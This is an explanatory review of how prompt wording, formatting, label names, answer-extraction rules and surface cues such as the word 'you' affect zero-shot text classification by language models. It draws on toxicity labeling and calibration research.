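# How text format and surface cues affect zero-shot classification by language models

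## What zero-shot classification is and where form can enter

Text classification means sorting texts into categories fixed in advance. *Harnessing the Intrinsic Knowledge of Pretrained Language Models for Challenging Text Classification* (Gao, 2024) gives the example of a news story about climate scientists, which most people would file under technology rather than sport. For a long time, computers needed labelled examples to do this. People sorted a few thousand texts by hand, and a program adjusted itself until it reproduced their decisions.

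Zero-shot classification sorts text into categories without using labelled examples. Someone writes an instruction, names the categories and gives the text to a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. According to *Navigating the Prompt Space* (2026), social scientists now often work this way, although custom-trained classifiers dominated their field until recently.

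A reader commented under an online news article, "I recommend you also read this awesome article", and added a link. The task is to label the comment toxic or not toxic. The usual definition of "toxic" comes from Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary behind the toxicity-scoring service Perspective API. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. The reader's comment doesn't fit this definition, and none of the people who rated it called it toxic. It comes from a large archive of news comments that Yue and Vance (2026) used in *"You" Is Not Toxic* to test language models as labelers.

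### How a probability becomes a label

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities, which add up to one and estimate how likely each token is to come next. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren, 2026) compares this to logistic regression with a vast number of possible outcomes instead of two.

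Nothing in that machinery is about toxicity. To get a label out of it, one has to arrange the text so that the next word is the label. A prompt template does this. It is a fixed piece of wording with a slot for the text, for instance:

*Comment: "[text]" This comment is ___*

Each category also needs a label name, a word that stands for it in the blank. "Toxic" could stand for the toxic category and "harmless" for the other one. van de Kar, Xia and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Prompt, Search! Mining-based Zero-Shot Learning with Language Models*, write the whole procedure in one line:

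$$\hat{c} = \arg\max_{c \in C} \; p\big(v(c) \mid t(x)\big)$$

Here *x* is the text, *t(x)* is the template with the text filled in, *C* is the set of categories and *v(c)* is the label name of category *c*. The chosen category is the one whose label name has the highest probability under the model after the filled template.

Suppose the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.03 and "toxic" 0.01 after the article comment. The remaining 0.96 goes to words that are not label names, such as "very" or "a". The formula uses only the label probabilities, so the prediction is "harmless". Many researchers divide each label's probability by the sum over the permitted labels, as *Few-Shot Text Generation with Pattern-Exploiting Training* (2020) does. This turns 0.03 and 0.01 into 0.75 and 0.25 without changing the prediction.

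The method requires a label name to fit the blank if and only if its category is correct, as *Automatically Identifying Words That Can Serve as Labels for Few-Shot Text Classification* (2020) explains. This condition is demanding, and "harmless" hardly meets it, because many non-toxic comments would more naturally continue with "helpful" or "about hockey".

The formula has no separate term for a text's meaning. The model receives the comment, the wording around it and the label names as tokens, and any of them can change the probabilities. Fang and colleagues point out that the most likely continuation is not necessarily the correct label.

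### From filling blanks to asking a chat model

Early work took two approaches. In one, Puri and Catanzaro (2019), in *Zero-shot Text Classification With Generative Language Models*, let the model write its answer. They trained GPT-2 to choose the right title for a web page from up to fifteen options. They then gave it new classification tasks as multiple-choice questions, such as "How is the text best described?" followed by the category names. Their larger model averaged 62.9 percent accuracy over six datasets, compared with 33.1 percent for random guessing and 91.9 percent for a model of the same size trained on each task. Because the model could write anything, it sometimes gave an answer that wasn't among the categories, such as "Education & Mathematics", a combination of "Education & Reference" and "Science & Mathematics".

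Schick and Schütze (2020), in *Exploiting Cloze Questions for Few Shot Text Classification and Natural Language Inference*, had the model fill in a blank with one of a set of permitted words. To test whether "Mia likes pie" and "Mia hates pie" contradict each other, they put a blank between the two sentences and compared how well "Yes" and "No" fitted it. They wrote six templates for sorting news stories into four topics. Without any training, accuracy averaged 69.5 percent across the templates and reached 79.4 percent with the best one, which cannot be identified without labelled data.

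Today most people do zero-shot classification by asking a chat model. Yue and Vance tell Claude Haiku 5.5, a model from Anthropic, that it is a careful content moderator. Their message describes four answers, from A for very toxic to D for not toxic, then gives the comment and asks for a single letter. A short program extracts the letter from the reply and counts A and B as toxic. Others ask for a reply in JSON, a standard format for structured data. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) does this for sixteen kinds of scanned document and counts a reply that names none of them as an error. Fang and colleagues note that without such a constraint, a model that should return a score may write "two" one time and a whole sentence the next.

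The formula still applies, with the letter now serving as the label name and the instructions plus the comment as the filled template. Yue and Vance also still use scoring for five open models whose probabilities they can inspect, reading the probability of the two toxic options directly instead of using a written answer.

### Five places where form can change the answer

Both the person who builds such a classifier and the person who writes the comment make choices that have nothing to do with whether the comment is rude.

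- The readout is the rule that turns the model's output into one label. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, flags 57.0 percent of Yue and Vance's news comments as toxic if the rule asks for more than half of the probability on the toxic answers, and 7.5 percent if they set the cut to match the crowd's own rate. The probabilities are the same in both cases.
- The prompt template can vary in wording and layout. Haiku flagged 22.5 percent of a sample under the four-answer question, 20.6 percent under a yes/no question and 20.1 percent when new wording ran the scale in the opposite direction. Totals this close can still hide comments that switched sides.
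- Label names matter even when they seem to say the same thing. When Puri and Catanzaro shortened "Positive Sentiment" and "Negative Sentiment" to "positive" and "negative", accuracy on one set of reviews fell from 63.2 to 35.9 percent, and 44 percent of the answers were no longer valid categories.
- The format of the text is how it is laid out or encoded. The article comment could arrive as a bare sentence or inside a JSON record, where braces, quotation marks and a field name become tokens like any others. Spacing alone can matter: Puri and Catanzaro removed the spaces from category names such as "Mean Of Transportation", which people could still read, and the model avoided choosing them.
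- Cues inside the text are the last way in. Haiku labels the article comment toxic, and not toxic once "they" replaces "you".

"You" is a surface cue here, a feature of wording that often accompanies a category but doesn't determine whether a text belongs to it. Insults often address the reader as "you", but so do book recommendations. In an older case from Jigsaw's own early evaluations, cited by Hartmann and colleagues, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it names an identity. Presumably the word "gay" had appeared in a lot of abuse.

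### Recognising a category or matching its surface

Failures like these make it unclear how the model arrives at a correct label. It may recognise the category, so that its answer depends on whatever makes a comment toxic, or it may match surface patterns that usually accompany toxic comments. Editing a text should affect the label differently in each case.

If the model recognises toxicity, its label should stay the same when only form changes and should change when the deciding content does. Replacing "you" with "they" to give "I recommend they also read this awesome article" makes the original no ruder or kinder, so the label should stay the same. "I recommend you also learn to read" keeps the opening and the "you" and contains no swear word, but it is an insult, so the label should change. A classifier that relied on the word "you" would do the reverse, changing its label for the harmless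 edit and keeping it for the insult.

Most real classifiers probably fall somewhere between the two, and labels give only a rough indication of where. An edit that raises the probability of "toxic" from 0.10 to 0.30 leaves the label unchanged, while a much smaller increase from 0.48 to 0.52 reverses it. Counting reversed labels therefore detects the influence of form mainly in borderline texts and can miss much of it elsewhere.

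### Why a high score does not settle it

Researchers usually judge a classifier by comparing its output with gold labels, the human labels treated as correct. Accuracy is the share of texts on which the two agree. Yue and Vance get their gold labels from crowd raters, typically four per comment, and count a comment as toxic when at least half of its raters call it toxic or very toxic. By this rule, 7.6 percent of their 1.25 million comments are toxic.

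Accuracy is a poor guide when a category is this rare. Haiku's error rates imply an accuracy of about 80 percent, while a program that called every comment "not toxic" would score 92.4 percent. Haiku correctly identifies 65 percent of the toxic comments but wrongly flags 18.8 percent of the non-toxic ones (its false-positive rate). A single human rater, judged against the majority of the others, has a false-positive rate of 6.5 percent. Because non-toxic comments outnumber toxic ones twelve to one, more than three quarters of the comments Haiku flags are ones the crowd considered acceptable.

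Even excellent scores can leave open whether a model recognises a category or only matches words associated with it. *Build, Borrow, or Just Fine-Tune?* (2026) tested models on sorting descriptions of attacks by type. On "Bombing/Explosion", Google's Gemini 3 Flash reached an F1 of 0.95, level with models trained on labelled data. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a category's texts that a classifier finds with the share of its picks that are right.) But descriptions of bombings tend to contain words like "bomb" and "detonated", and a plain search for those words might do nearly as well. On "Unknown", the zero-shot models scored between 0.03 and 0.09. They may have been relying on word matching, which fails when a category has no typical words. Or they may recognise categories well but have never learned what the human coders meant by "Unknown", which is the explanation the paper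 favours.

A test can mislead when its data contain a confound, a feature that varies together with the category. If every toxic comment in a test set contains "you" and no harmless one does, a search for "you" scores 100 percent, the same as a perfect toxicity classifier. If the test set is then doubled by adding harmless comments with "you" and toxic comments without it, the search's score drops to 50 percent while the classifier's stays at 100.

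Researchers who work with images and robots have for some time tested for shortcut learning by pairing inputs with misleading cues. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) tests image classifiers on birds in conflicting environments, such as a waterbird on land, to see whether they respond to the bird or the scenery. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) defines the problem formally for robots. The intended policy chooses an action from the instruction and the relevant visual information, while a shortcut policy uses an irrelevant visual cue in place of the instruction. Both policies can produce the same behaviour as long as each instruction always comes with its own cue, but they behave differently when an instruction comes with the wrong one.

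In those experiments the researchers know which cue went with which task, because they have the training data. A zero-shot classifier has no training set for its task, so any such association has to come from the model's general training text. Work by Van de Kar and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They searched a web corpus for sentences that follow phrases like "was good." or "was bad.", took these as examples of positive and negative text, and trained a classifier on them. With similar searches for other tasks, the method beat prompting by 8.8 points on average. So raw text already contains something close to labelled examples, which a simple pattern search can find. They think this explains some of prompting's success, but not all of it, because the best search patterns were not the best prompts.

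A classifier that responds to form is not always making a mistake. A sonnet is defined partly by its fourteen lines, so a poem classifier that ignored line breaks would miss part of what makes a poem a sonnet. Toxicity is a harder case because rudeness lies partly in how something is said, and a polite paraphrase of an insult may really belong in the non-toxic category. Whether a feature is part of the category or only a surface cue depends on how the people who set the task define the category. They need to define it before they can use edited texts to test whether a model relies on surface cues.

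## Reading the label out of the model's answer

Testing whether a classifier reacts to rudeness or to the word "you" requires a label, but a language model produces only probabilities and text. A program can get the label by comparing the probabilities of the label names, searching the written answer for a label name, forcing the answer into a fixed structure, or having a second model interpret a free-form answer. Some of the sensitivity to form that researchers have reported arises at this step and has little to do with how the model handles the text it is classifying.

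### Comparing label probabilities

This readout needs the token probabilities. Open models provide them, but whether closed models do depends on the company. Proboszcz and Cichosz (2026) report in *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* that GPT-4.1 was the last OpenAI series to offer them at the time of writing.

The label also has to be the first thing the model would write, and chat models often start with something else. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that the chat version of Gemma 4 31B, an open Google model, put 0.995 of its probability on a single opening token when answering school maths problems. If a model classifying a news comment put that much probability on "The" or "Based", the label names would share at most 0.005.

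Reading the label from the first token can lower measured accuracy. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the option whose first token was most probable with the option the model then wrote. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the two differed on 51.4 percent of exam questions, and accuracy was 34.9 percent by the first token and 41.0 percent by the written answer. One remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model. Proboszcz and Cichosz supplied a brace, a field name and a colon, after which "true" or "false" is the natural next word.

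### Synonyms that take probability from a label

Even when the label does come first, other words can express the same category. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named this problem in *Surface Form Competition*. They asked GPT-3 for the most populous nation in North America. It scored "USA" higher than "Canada", but when they replaced "USA" with "U.S. of A.", it scored "Canada" higher.

Suppose that after an insult a model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.03 and "toxic", "rude" and "nasty" 0.02 each. Words for the toxic category hold 0.06, twice as much as "harmless", yet the readout looks only at "toxic" and returns "harmless". *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) measures the loss as

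$$\mathrm{SFC} = \sum_{\ell} \big( P(G_\ell \mid x) - P(\ell \mid x) \big)$$

where *G*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the set of all expressions that mean the same as label name ℓ, including ℓ itself. In the example the loss is 0.04, all of it on the toxic side. Nobody can list every synonym, but the same paper gives a test that doesn't require it. Competition cannot change the prediction if the probability outside the label names is smaller than the gap between the top two labels. With labels at 0.60 and 0.35, only 0.05 lies outside and the gap is 0.25, so the prediction is safe. In the insult example 0.95 lies outside and the gap is 0.01.

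To keep labels from losing merely because they are rare phrases, Holtzman and colleagues divided each label's probability after the full prompt by its probability after a bare cue such as "the answer is:". With the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy rose from 47.2 to 58.4 percent at sorting questions by type and from 63.6 to 71.4 percent at judging film reviews, but fell from 75.4 to 74.7 percent on news topics.

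The researchers also checked that competition was the cause. "It was 3 AM" and "it was 3:30AM" are about equally good reasons for a bar to have closed, but GPT-3 gave them log-probabilities of about −16 and −20, making the first roughly fifty times as probable. The researchers then reversed the task and measured how well each reason predicted the bar's closing. GPT-3 was now scoring the same string both times, so there were no competing strings, and both reasons scored about −12.

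### Labels the model favours in advance

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) found in *Calibrate Before Use* that GPT-3 is biased toward certain labels. When it sorted texts into fourteen equally common topics without examples, it chose "book" eleven times as often as "artist". It tended to choose a label more often if the label's name was common on the web (a correlation of 0.67). In a sentiment prompt with two solved examples, GPT-3 rated the string "N/A" 61.8 percent positive, although a string without content should score 50 percent.

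Their correction, contextual calibration, measures this lean and divides it out:

$$q_c = \frac{p_c(x) / p_c(\varnothing)}{\sum_{k} p_k(x) / p_k(\varnothing)}$$

Here *p*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) is the probability of label *c* for the text, and *p*<sub>c</sub>(∅) is its probability for an empty input. For example, if a model gives a review 0.6 positive and 0.4 negative, and an empty input 0.7 and 0.3, dividing yields 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.857 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.333. Rescaled to sum to one, these become about 0.39 and 0.61. The label changes to negative because the review's probability of being positive, 0.6, is lower than the empty input's 0.7.

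With two labels, this is equivalent to raising the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a family of corrections this way. Each one compares the text's score with a reference point, which comes from an empty input, random words from the same domain, or the average of a batch of real texts.

The method then works only if the reference is neutral. *Batch Calibration* (2023) showed that "N/A" is not neutral when the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "N/A" follows from "N/A", so the model leans towards "entailment". The paper instead uses the batch average as the reference, which avoids this problem but looks risky for rare categories. If 7.6 percent of comments are toxic, a threshold at the average score would presumably flag far more than that.

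Models newer than GPT-3 also show label bias. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, found it in twelve open models, though it was usually weaker in the larger and the instruction-tuned ones. All twelve leaned moderately towards "No" on yes/no questions. Contextual calibration raised the score of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B from 59.0 to 70.8 percent on one yes/no reading test, but lowered it by 9.5 to 14 points on four-option exam questions, where the model already had little bias. The instruction-tuned version lost at most 1.7 points on those questions.

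Bhatt and Ivanova's own method subtracts each label's average score over about a hundred questions, balanced across the correct answers. It did better on the reading test (a gain of 28.9 points), but balancing the questions requires gold labels, which a zero-shot user may not have. The correction also has to be measured again for each setup, because it kept most of its benefit in only about one case in ten when moved to another model or prompt.

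### Label names of unequal length

A label name of several tokens is scored by the product of their probabilities, so each extra token can only lower its score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, found that Llama 3.1 8B over-predicted short topics such as "Health" and "Sports" for this reason. The usual fix is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, but this favors long labels. Suppose "Sports" has a probability of 0.30, and the three tokens of "Business & Finance" have 0.20, 0.90 and 0.90. "Business & Finance" loses to "Sports" with a product of 0.16 but wins with a geometric mean of 0.55, although its last two tokens had high probabilities only because little else could follow "Business".

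Contextual calibration worsens classification unless the probabilities are first corrected for length. With five solved examples in the prompt, Llama's average F1 over eight datasets was 54.2 out of 100 with raw probabilities, 15.4 with calibration alone and 63.5 with both corrections.

Newer results suggest that length bias may be mainly a problem with underspecified prompts. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, tested eleven open models on five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. For plain-text labels, accuracy was 0.723 whether or not they corrected for length. Their prompts listed the permitted labels, which Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense had deliberately left out, and their models were mostly newer. Length bias did return when the labels were inside forced JSON, where simple averaging over tokens lowered accuracy from 0.713 to 0.681.

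### Searching the written answer

String matching needs only the text of the reply, so it works with any model, but the search rule can pick the wrong label. A search for "toxic" also matches "not toxic", and a search for "positive" matches "very positive", so Cook and Song look for the longest label first. A reply that includes reasoning may mention every label before giving the final answer. The parser in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore uses the last valid answer inside a box, the format the model was told to use. If there is none, it uses the last label that appears as a separate word, and if there is no such label, it marks the answer invalid.

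The rule used to extract an answer can greatly change measured accuracy, even when the model's text stays the same. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, generated one set of answers to 1,319 school maths problems with Qwen3-8B and scored it with three search rules. Accuracy was 90.37 percent when the rule took the last number in the answer, 87.87 percent when it took the number after a set marker, and 54.59 percent when it searched more loosely for typical phrases. In another of Verma's runs, the program cut answers off after eight tokens, and accuracy was 0.08 percent instead of 93.18 percent. A one-word label would fit within that limit, but a model that reasons first might be cut off before it gives its label.

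Some replies contain no label. Proboszcz and Cichosz asked models whether to include medical abstracts in a review, yes or no, and one reply ended "I'd say: Maybe." Their program counted such replies as "no", the more common category, which did little harm because they made up at most 0.03 percent of any test. The same rule would do much more harm in some of the cases reported in *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025). Most models in that study almost always gave a usable label, but Gemma 3 1B failed to do so on 34.4 percent of texts in a fake-news task.

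### Forcing a structure

A model asked for JSON may still write something else. Constrained decoding prevents this by setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, but the answer can still be wrong. In *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026), all 21 models produced acceptable JSON more than 84 percent of the time, but none got more than 80.4 percent of the values right.

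Researchers disagree about whether forcing the output format lowers accuracy. Verma attributes the loss to the decoder rather than the request for JSON. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that forcing cannot lower accuracy as long as the prompt and expected format stay the same and the right answer fits the format. For example, if the right answer has probability 0.5 and badly formatted replies have probability 0.2, removing those replies raises the right answer's probability to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. In their experiments on maths and letter puzzles, forcing matched or beat free writing when the prompt and format were the same. They attribute most of the losses in earlier work to comparisons that changed both.

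Cook and Song found a small loss in classification, from 0.723 with requested JSON to 0.715 with forced JSON. This is compatible with Nguyen and colleagues' result, because they count a badly formatted answer as wrong, while a tolerant parser can often still extract the label. When their output was unconstrained, Cook and Song's models added bullet points, markdown or the word "Answer:", which a program can remove.

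According to *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), how much damage it does to force a model's answer into a fixed format depends on how much probability the permitted answers had beforehand. The paper proposes letting the model write a draft freely and forcing the format only afterwards. For a model with a billion parameters, this raised the share of maths answers that were both correct and valid from 15.24 to 39.0 percent.

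### Giving the answer to a second model

A second model can extract the label from replies that no search rule covers, but this requires another call and can introduce another error. *LogicSkills* (2026) checked a hundred such extractions and put their accuracy at 98 to 99 percent. In the one clear failure, the first model changed its answer midway and the second missed the change. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) has the model state its final answer again in an extra step, which worked better than hand-written rules for models that reason at length.

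Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, used a second model to test how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts is real. They ran seven models on six benchmarks, each with twelve templates that varied the instructions. For multiple-choice questions, the templates also varied whether the options had letters or numbers and what form the reply should take. They first used the usual scoring methods, which were option probabilities for the three multiple-choice benchmarks and extraction rules for two of the open-ended ones. They then had Gemini 2.0 Flash judge whether each written answer matched the correct one.

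On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under probability scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. The templates also agreed more on the ranking of the four open models, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Three students marked a sample of the answers by hand and mostly agreed with the judge (Cohen's kappa of 0.92 overall). Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation.

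The case that probability scoring misreads answers is strong. An accuracy of 0.25 is chance level with four options, and one template told the model to reply "I have chosen option" followed by its choice, so a program that expects the letter first would check the wrong position. But the experiment changed both the scorer and what was scored, since the judge read the written answer instead of the probabilities. On the maths benchmark, where the customary method was a careful parser of written answers, the parser was about as stable as the judge (0.959 against 0.965). Much of the gain may therefore come from reading the written answer, whether a judge or a parser does it.

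Some sensitivity remained under the judge. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the rank correlation for the same four models reached only 0.50. In the hand-marked sample, Gemma 2 was either right under all twelve templates or wrong under all twelve on 86 percent of the ARC questions, but on only 52 percent of the GPQA ones. Someone labelling comments needs stable individual answers as well as a stable average.

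The conclusion is even harder to apply to classification. These benchmarks use questions with known answers, whereas Cook and Song point out that uncertainty in classification comes more from ambiguity in the task. Rewording a request for toxic comments can change what counts as toxic. The judge is also a zero-shot classifier, with "match" and "no match" as its categories. Because it works by seeing the correct answer, it can grade a classifier but can't label a new comment. The readout also doesn't explain everything. Claude Haiku's label for the article recommendation changed when "they" replaced "you", even though Haiku was writing a single letter, which leaves little to misread. When the readout is at fault, the user still gets the wrong label.

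### Choosing a readout and noticing when it fails

The table directly compares Cook and Song's averages over nine of their models. The last column gives the probability that a correct label receives more confidence than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Readout | Accuracy | Telling right from wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label name found in free text | 0.724 | 0.500 |
| Letter found in free text | 0.671 | 0.500 |
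| JSON on request | 0.723 | 0.500 |
| JSON on request, with stated confidence after the label | 0.722 | 0.658 |
| Forced JSON | 0.715 | 0.500 |
| Label probabilities | 0.723 | 0.764 |
| Free text, then the probability that the model calls its answer true | 0.724 | 0.741 |

When only labels are needed, having the model write the label name and reading it with a strict parser works as well as any other method here, and it can be used with closed models. Answering with option letters is convenient but lowers scores by several points on average, not counting any effect of option order. The most accurate model, Gemma 4 31B, lost less than half a point when it answered with letters in forced JSON.

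Token probabilities are worth the extra effort when a person will review doubtful cases or when the decision threshold needs adjusting. On fifteen sets of medical abstracts, Proboszcz and Cichosz scored how well each readout ranked the relevant ones first, on a scale from 0 to 1. Single-word answers scored 0.228, ratings from 0 to 5 scored 0.257, and token probabilities scored 0.362. The measure favours probabilities because a yes or no cannot rank abstracts that get the same answer, but users often need a ranking. For open models, the method in the last row of the table is a reasonable compromise because it keeps the written label and adds a usable confidence score.

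Invalid answers are the easiest warning sign to count, unless the program replaces them with a default label without recording it. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* excludes them from its accuracy figure, so it also reports the share of valid answers. The share of invalid answers can differ sharply between models of one family. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), the search rule failed on 97.6 percent of the smallest EuroLLM model's answers to ARC-Challenge and on none of the next larger model's. Replies that stop exactly at the length limit are another warning sign.

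Probability readout always returns a valid label, so its failures are harder to see. If an empty input strongly favors one label, that suggests label bias. Comparing the top label with the written answer on a few dozen texts will show whether the model is starting its reply with something other than a label. A low total probability on the label names is a sign of the same problem and requires no extra calls, but it has to be measured before rescaling. Rescaling turns 0.0003 and 0.0001 into 0.75 and 0.25, which makes the model look confident.

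## Wording and laying out the prompt

After choosing a readout, a user still has to write the prompt template. To a person, "Comment:" and "COMMENT -" introduce a comment equally well. In early experiments, differences this small could determine whether a classifier worked at all. The effects are much smaller in newer experiments, at least for large models whose prompts explain the task.

### Colons, capitals and spaces

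Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, measured these effects with a program named FormatSpread. It treats a prompt as a series of fields, each with a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for text. It varies the separators, the capitals in the descriptors, the spacing between fields and the numbering of any options, but leaves the words alone. For formats *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>n</sub> and a dataset *D*, the spread is the gap between the best and the worst accuracy:

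$$\text{spread} = \max_i \, \text{acc}(p_i, D) - \min_i \, \text{acc}(p_i, D)$$

With ten random formats for each of 53 tasks, the median spread between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. The largest spread for LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, was 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread was 6.4 points and the largest was 56 over 320 formats.

A single change to punctuation or capitalization could change accuracy substantially. In a task that asks which of four kinds of stereotype a passage contains, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3 to 82.6 percent. Random guessing would get about 25 percent right, so at 4.3 percent the model was probably giving nearly every passage the same wrong label. This looks like the label bias that calibration tries to remove, caused here by punctuation. In another task, writing "comment" and "answer" in lower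 case instead of capitals raised accuracy from 61.4 to 71.4 percent.

The effects were also hard to predict. When Sclar and colleagues made two single changes in a row, accuracy moved in the same direction both times in about a third of cases, as expected if the three accuracies were in random order. Improving a prompt one punctuation mark at a time is therefore unlikely to work. Good formats also did not carry over well between models. In about one in seven cases where either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a different format.

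These results all come from few-shot prompts, which contained solved examples in the same format as the text to classify. A new separator changed those examples too, so the 76-point spread is not an estimate for a zero-shot classifier. The spread is the gap between the best and worst formats, so it also grows with the number of formats tried. Going from ten formats to twenty would widen it by at least five points on about 17 percent of tasks.

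### Prompts that leave out the task

Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification*, suspected that much of the reported sensitivity came from underspecified prompts. They compared ten minimal templates with ten instruction templates on each of three tasks. For film reviews, a minimal template gives the review followed by "All in all, the film was", while an instruction template asks for the sentiment and lists "negative" and "positive" as the only options. They took the minimal templates from earlier studies, based the instruction templates on earlier work, and used GPT-4o to generate more where they found too few.

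On SST2, a set of film-review sentences, the base version of LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 69.2 percent with the minimal templates and 85.4 percent with the instructions. The standard deviation across templates fell from 7.3 to 4.3 points. These scores come from comparing label probabilities. When a program instead searched the written answer for a label, the model scored 4.1 percent with the minimal templates and 72.7 percent with the instructions, because after a minimal template it often kept writing about the film.

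Instructions did not always help. When Pecher and colleagues compared label probabilities, all three base models did worse with instructions on AG News, which has four news topics. LLaMA-2-13B fell from 60.5 to 49.4 percent. The smaller LLaMA-3.2-3B also fell from 82.6 to 77.6 percent on film reviews, and its results varied more across templates.

This may be partly because a base model has only learned to continue text. "The news article is about" leads naturally into a topic, while an instruction helps only a model that follows instructions. Consistent with this, instructions raised the accuracy of the chat version of LLaMA-2-13B on AG News from 61.6 to 70.4 percent.

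Minimal templates also leave very little probability for the label names. On AG News, LLaMA-3.1-8B gave the four labels a total probability of about 0.0005 after a minimal template and about 0.33 after an instruction. The order of very small probabilities can evidently still carry information about the topic, although Pecher and colleagues consider decisions based on them more or less random. Even the minimal templates with below-average label probabilities got 65.9 percent of the articles right, compared with the 25 percent expected by chance. Within each kind of template, however, those that gave the labels more probability were also more accurate, which supports treating a low total as a warning sign.

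To find where in the model underspecification does harm, Pecher and colleagues trained a linear probe for each layer, a simple classifier that predicts the correct label from the model's internal activations. In the middle layers, the probes did well with both kinds of template, and only slightly better with instructions. Their accuracy peaked around layer 20 and then fell towards chance, except in LLaMA-2, where it fell much earlier. The researchers conclude that the model computes the answer with either kind of template, and that underspecification does harm mainly in the final layers, where the model turns its activations into words.

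The similar results in the middle layers support this, although a probe learns from gold labels and may find information the model never uses. The probes' fall to chance is harder to interpret, because a model's label scores are nearly a linear function of its last activations. If comparing those scores gives the right sentiment 85 percent of the time, some linear classifier on the same activations could do as well, so part of the fall may come from how the probes were trained.

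Underspecification also can't explain all the older results. Pecher and colleagues list FormatSpread among the studies that used prompts without instructions, but in that study Sclar and colleagues put each task's instruction at the top of the prompt and added solved examples. The large spreads they found more likely came from the limits of the 2023 models.

### Full codebooks and newer models

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, tested the other extreme, prompts that contain everything a human coder would get. They used three codebooks from economics experiments in which players message each other during a game. Coders use one to recognise promises and the other two to rate the strategic thinking in a message. Two people had labelled every message, and the test included only the messages they agreed on: 1,494 for promises, 493 from a voting game and 851 from a set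 of coordination games.

The researchers split each codebook into category definitions, a description of the game, the theory behind the categories and solved examples. They varied these parts separately, in prompts ranging from a one-line instruction to 1,000 to 1,500 words. They also tried five layouts of the same content: headers and bullets in markdown (a simple markup for formatting text), titles with bullets, titles with prose, bullets alone, and plain text. Four models handled about 703,000 requests. All replies were structured JSON containing the label, so differences between prompts are unlikely to come from how the label was extracted.

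With full codebooks, layout hardly mattered. Changing from markdown to another layout significantly changed accuracy in only two of 48 comparisons across four models and three tasks. With the one-line instruction, it did so in twelve of the 48. Six of those twelve came from the smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, and they included both gains and losses, so no layout was better in general.

Other surface changes had similarly little effect. Translating prompts into Turkish or German and back changed accuracy by less than one point when the prompt had no examples. Padding the codebook with irrelevant text made no significant difference to GPT 5.4, and neither did giving the model a role, such as a behavioural economist, when the codebook was complete. A sentence naming the kind of game helped GPT 5.4 by about three points in each of three comparisons, but such a sentence adds information as well as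 changing the style.

Content had a much larger effect, but only on some tasks. The table gives the percentage of messages each model labelled correctly without solved examples or step-by-step reasoning.

| Model | Promises: one line | Promises: codebook | Voting game: one line | Voting game: codebook | Coordination games: one line | Coordination games: codebook |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 47.4 | 81.3 | 49.6 | 81.0 |
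| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 | 64.3 | 52.5 | 70.2 | 53.1 | 68.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 | 66.2 | 50.1 | 83.0 | 43.6 | 74.6 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 | 63.3 | 53.1 | 70.8 | 38.8 | 64.4 |

Çelebi and Penczynski explain the contrast by distinguishing recognition-heavy from learning-heavy tasks. Classifying promises is recognition-heavy because people make and discuss promises all the time, so the concept is already in the model's training text and the prompt only has to name it. The strategic tasks are learning-heavy because they use a technical scale from game theory. Roughly, a level-0 player doesn't think about the others, a level-1 player responds to level-0 players, and so on. The model has to learn what these levels mean from the prompt, and a one-line request to rate strategic thinking from 0 to 3 doesn't define them.

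Adding the 21 solved examples from the promise codebook to the full written instructions raised GPT 5.4's score from 74.2 to 88.2 percent. If the model had only needed to recognise an ordinary concept, the examples should have helped less. They probably helped because the model could already recognise a promise but needed to see where these coders separated promises from empty talk, which the examples showed better than the written rules. But in the voting game, examples added only 2.6 points to the full instructions. Tasks probably combine the difficulty of recognising a concept with that of applying the coders' threshold for it. For example, a model may easily recognise an insult but misjudge how rude a comment has to be before a particular group of raters calls it toxic.

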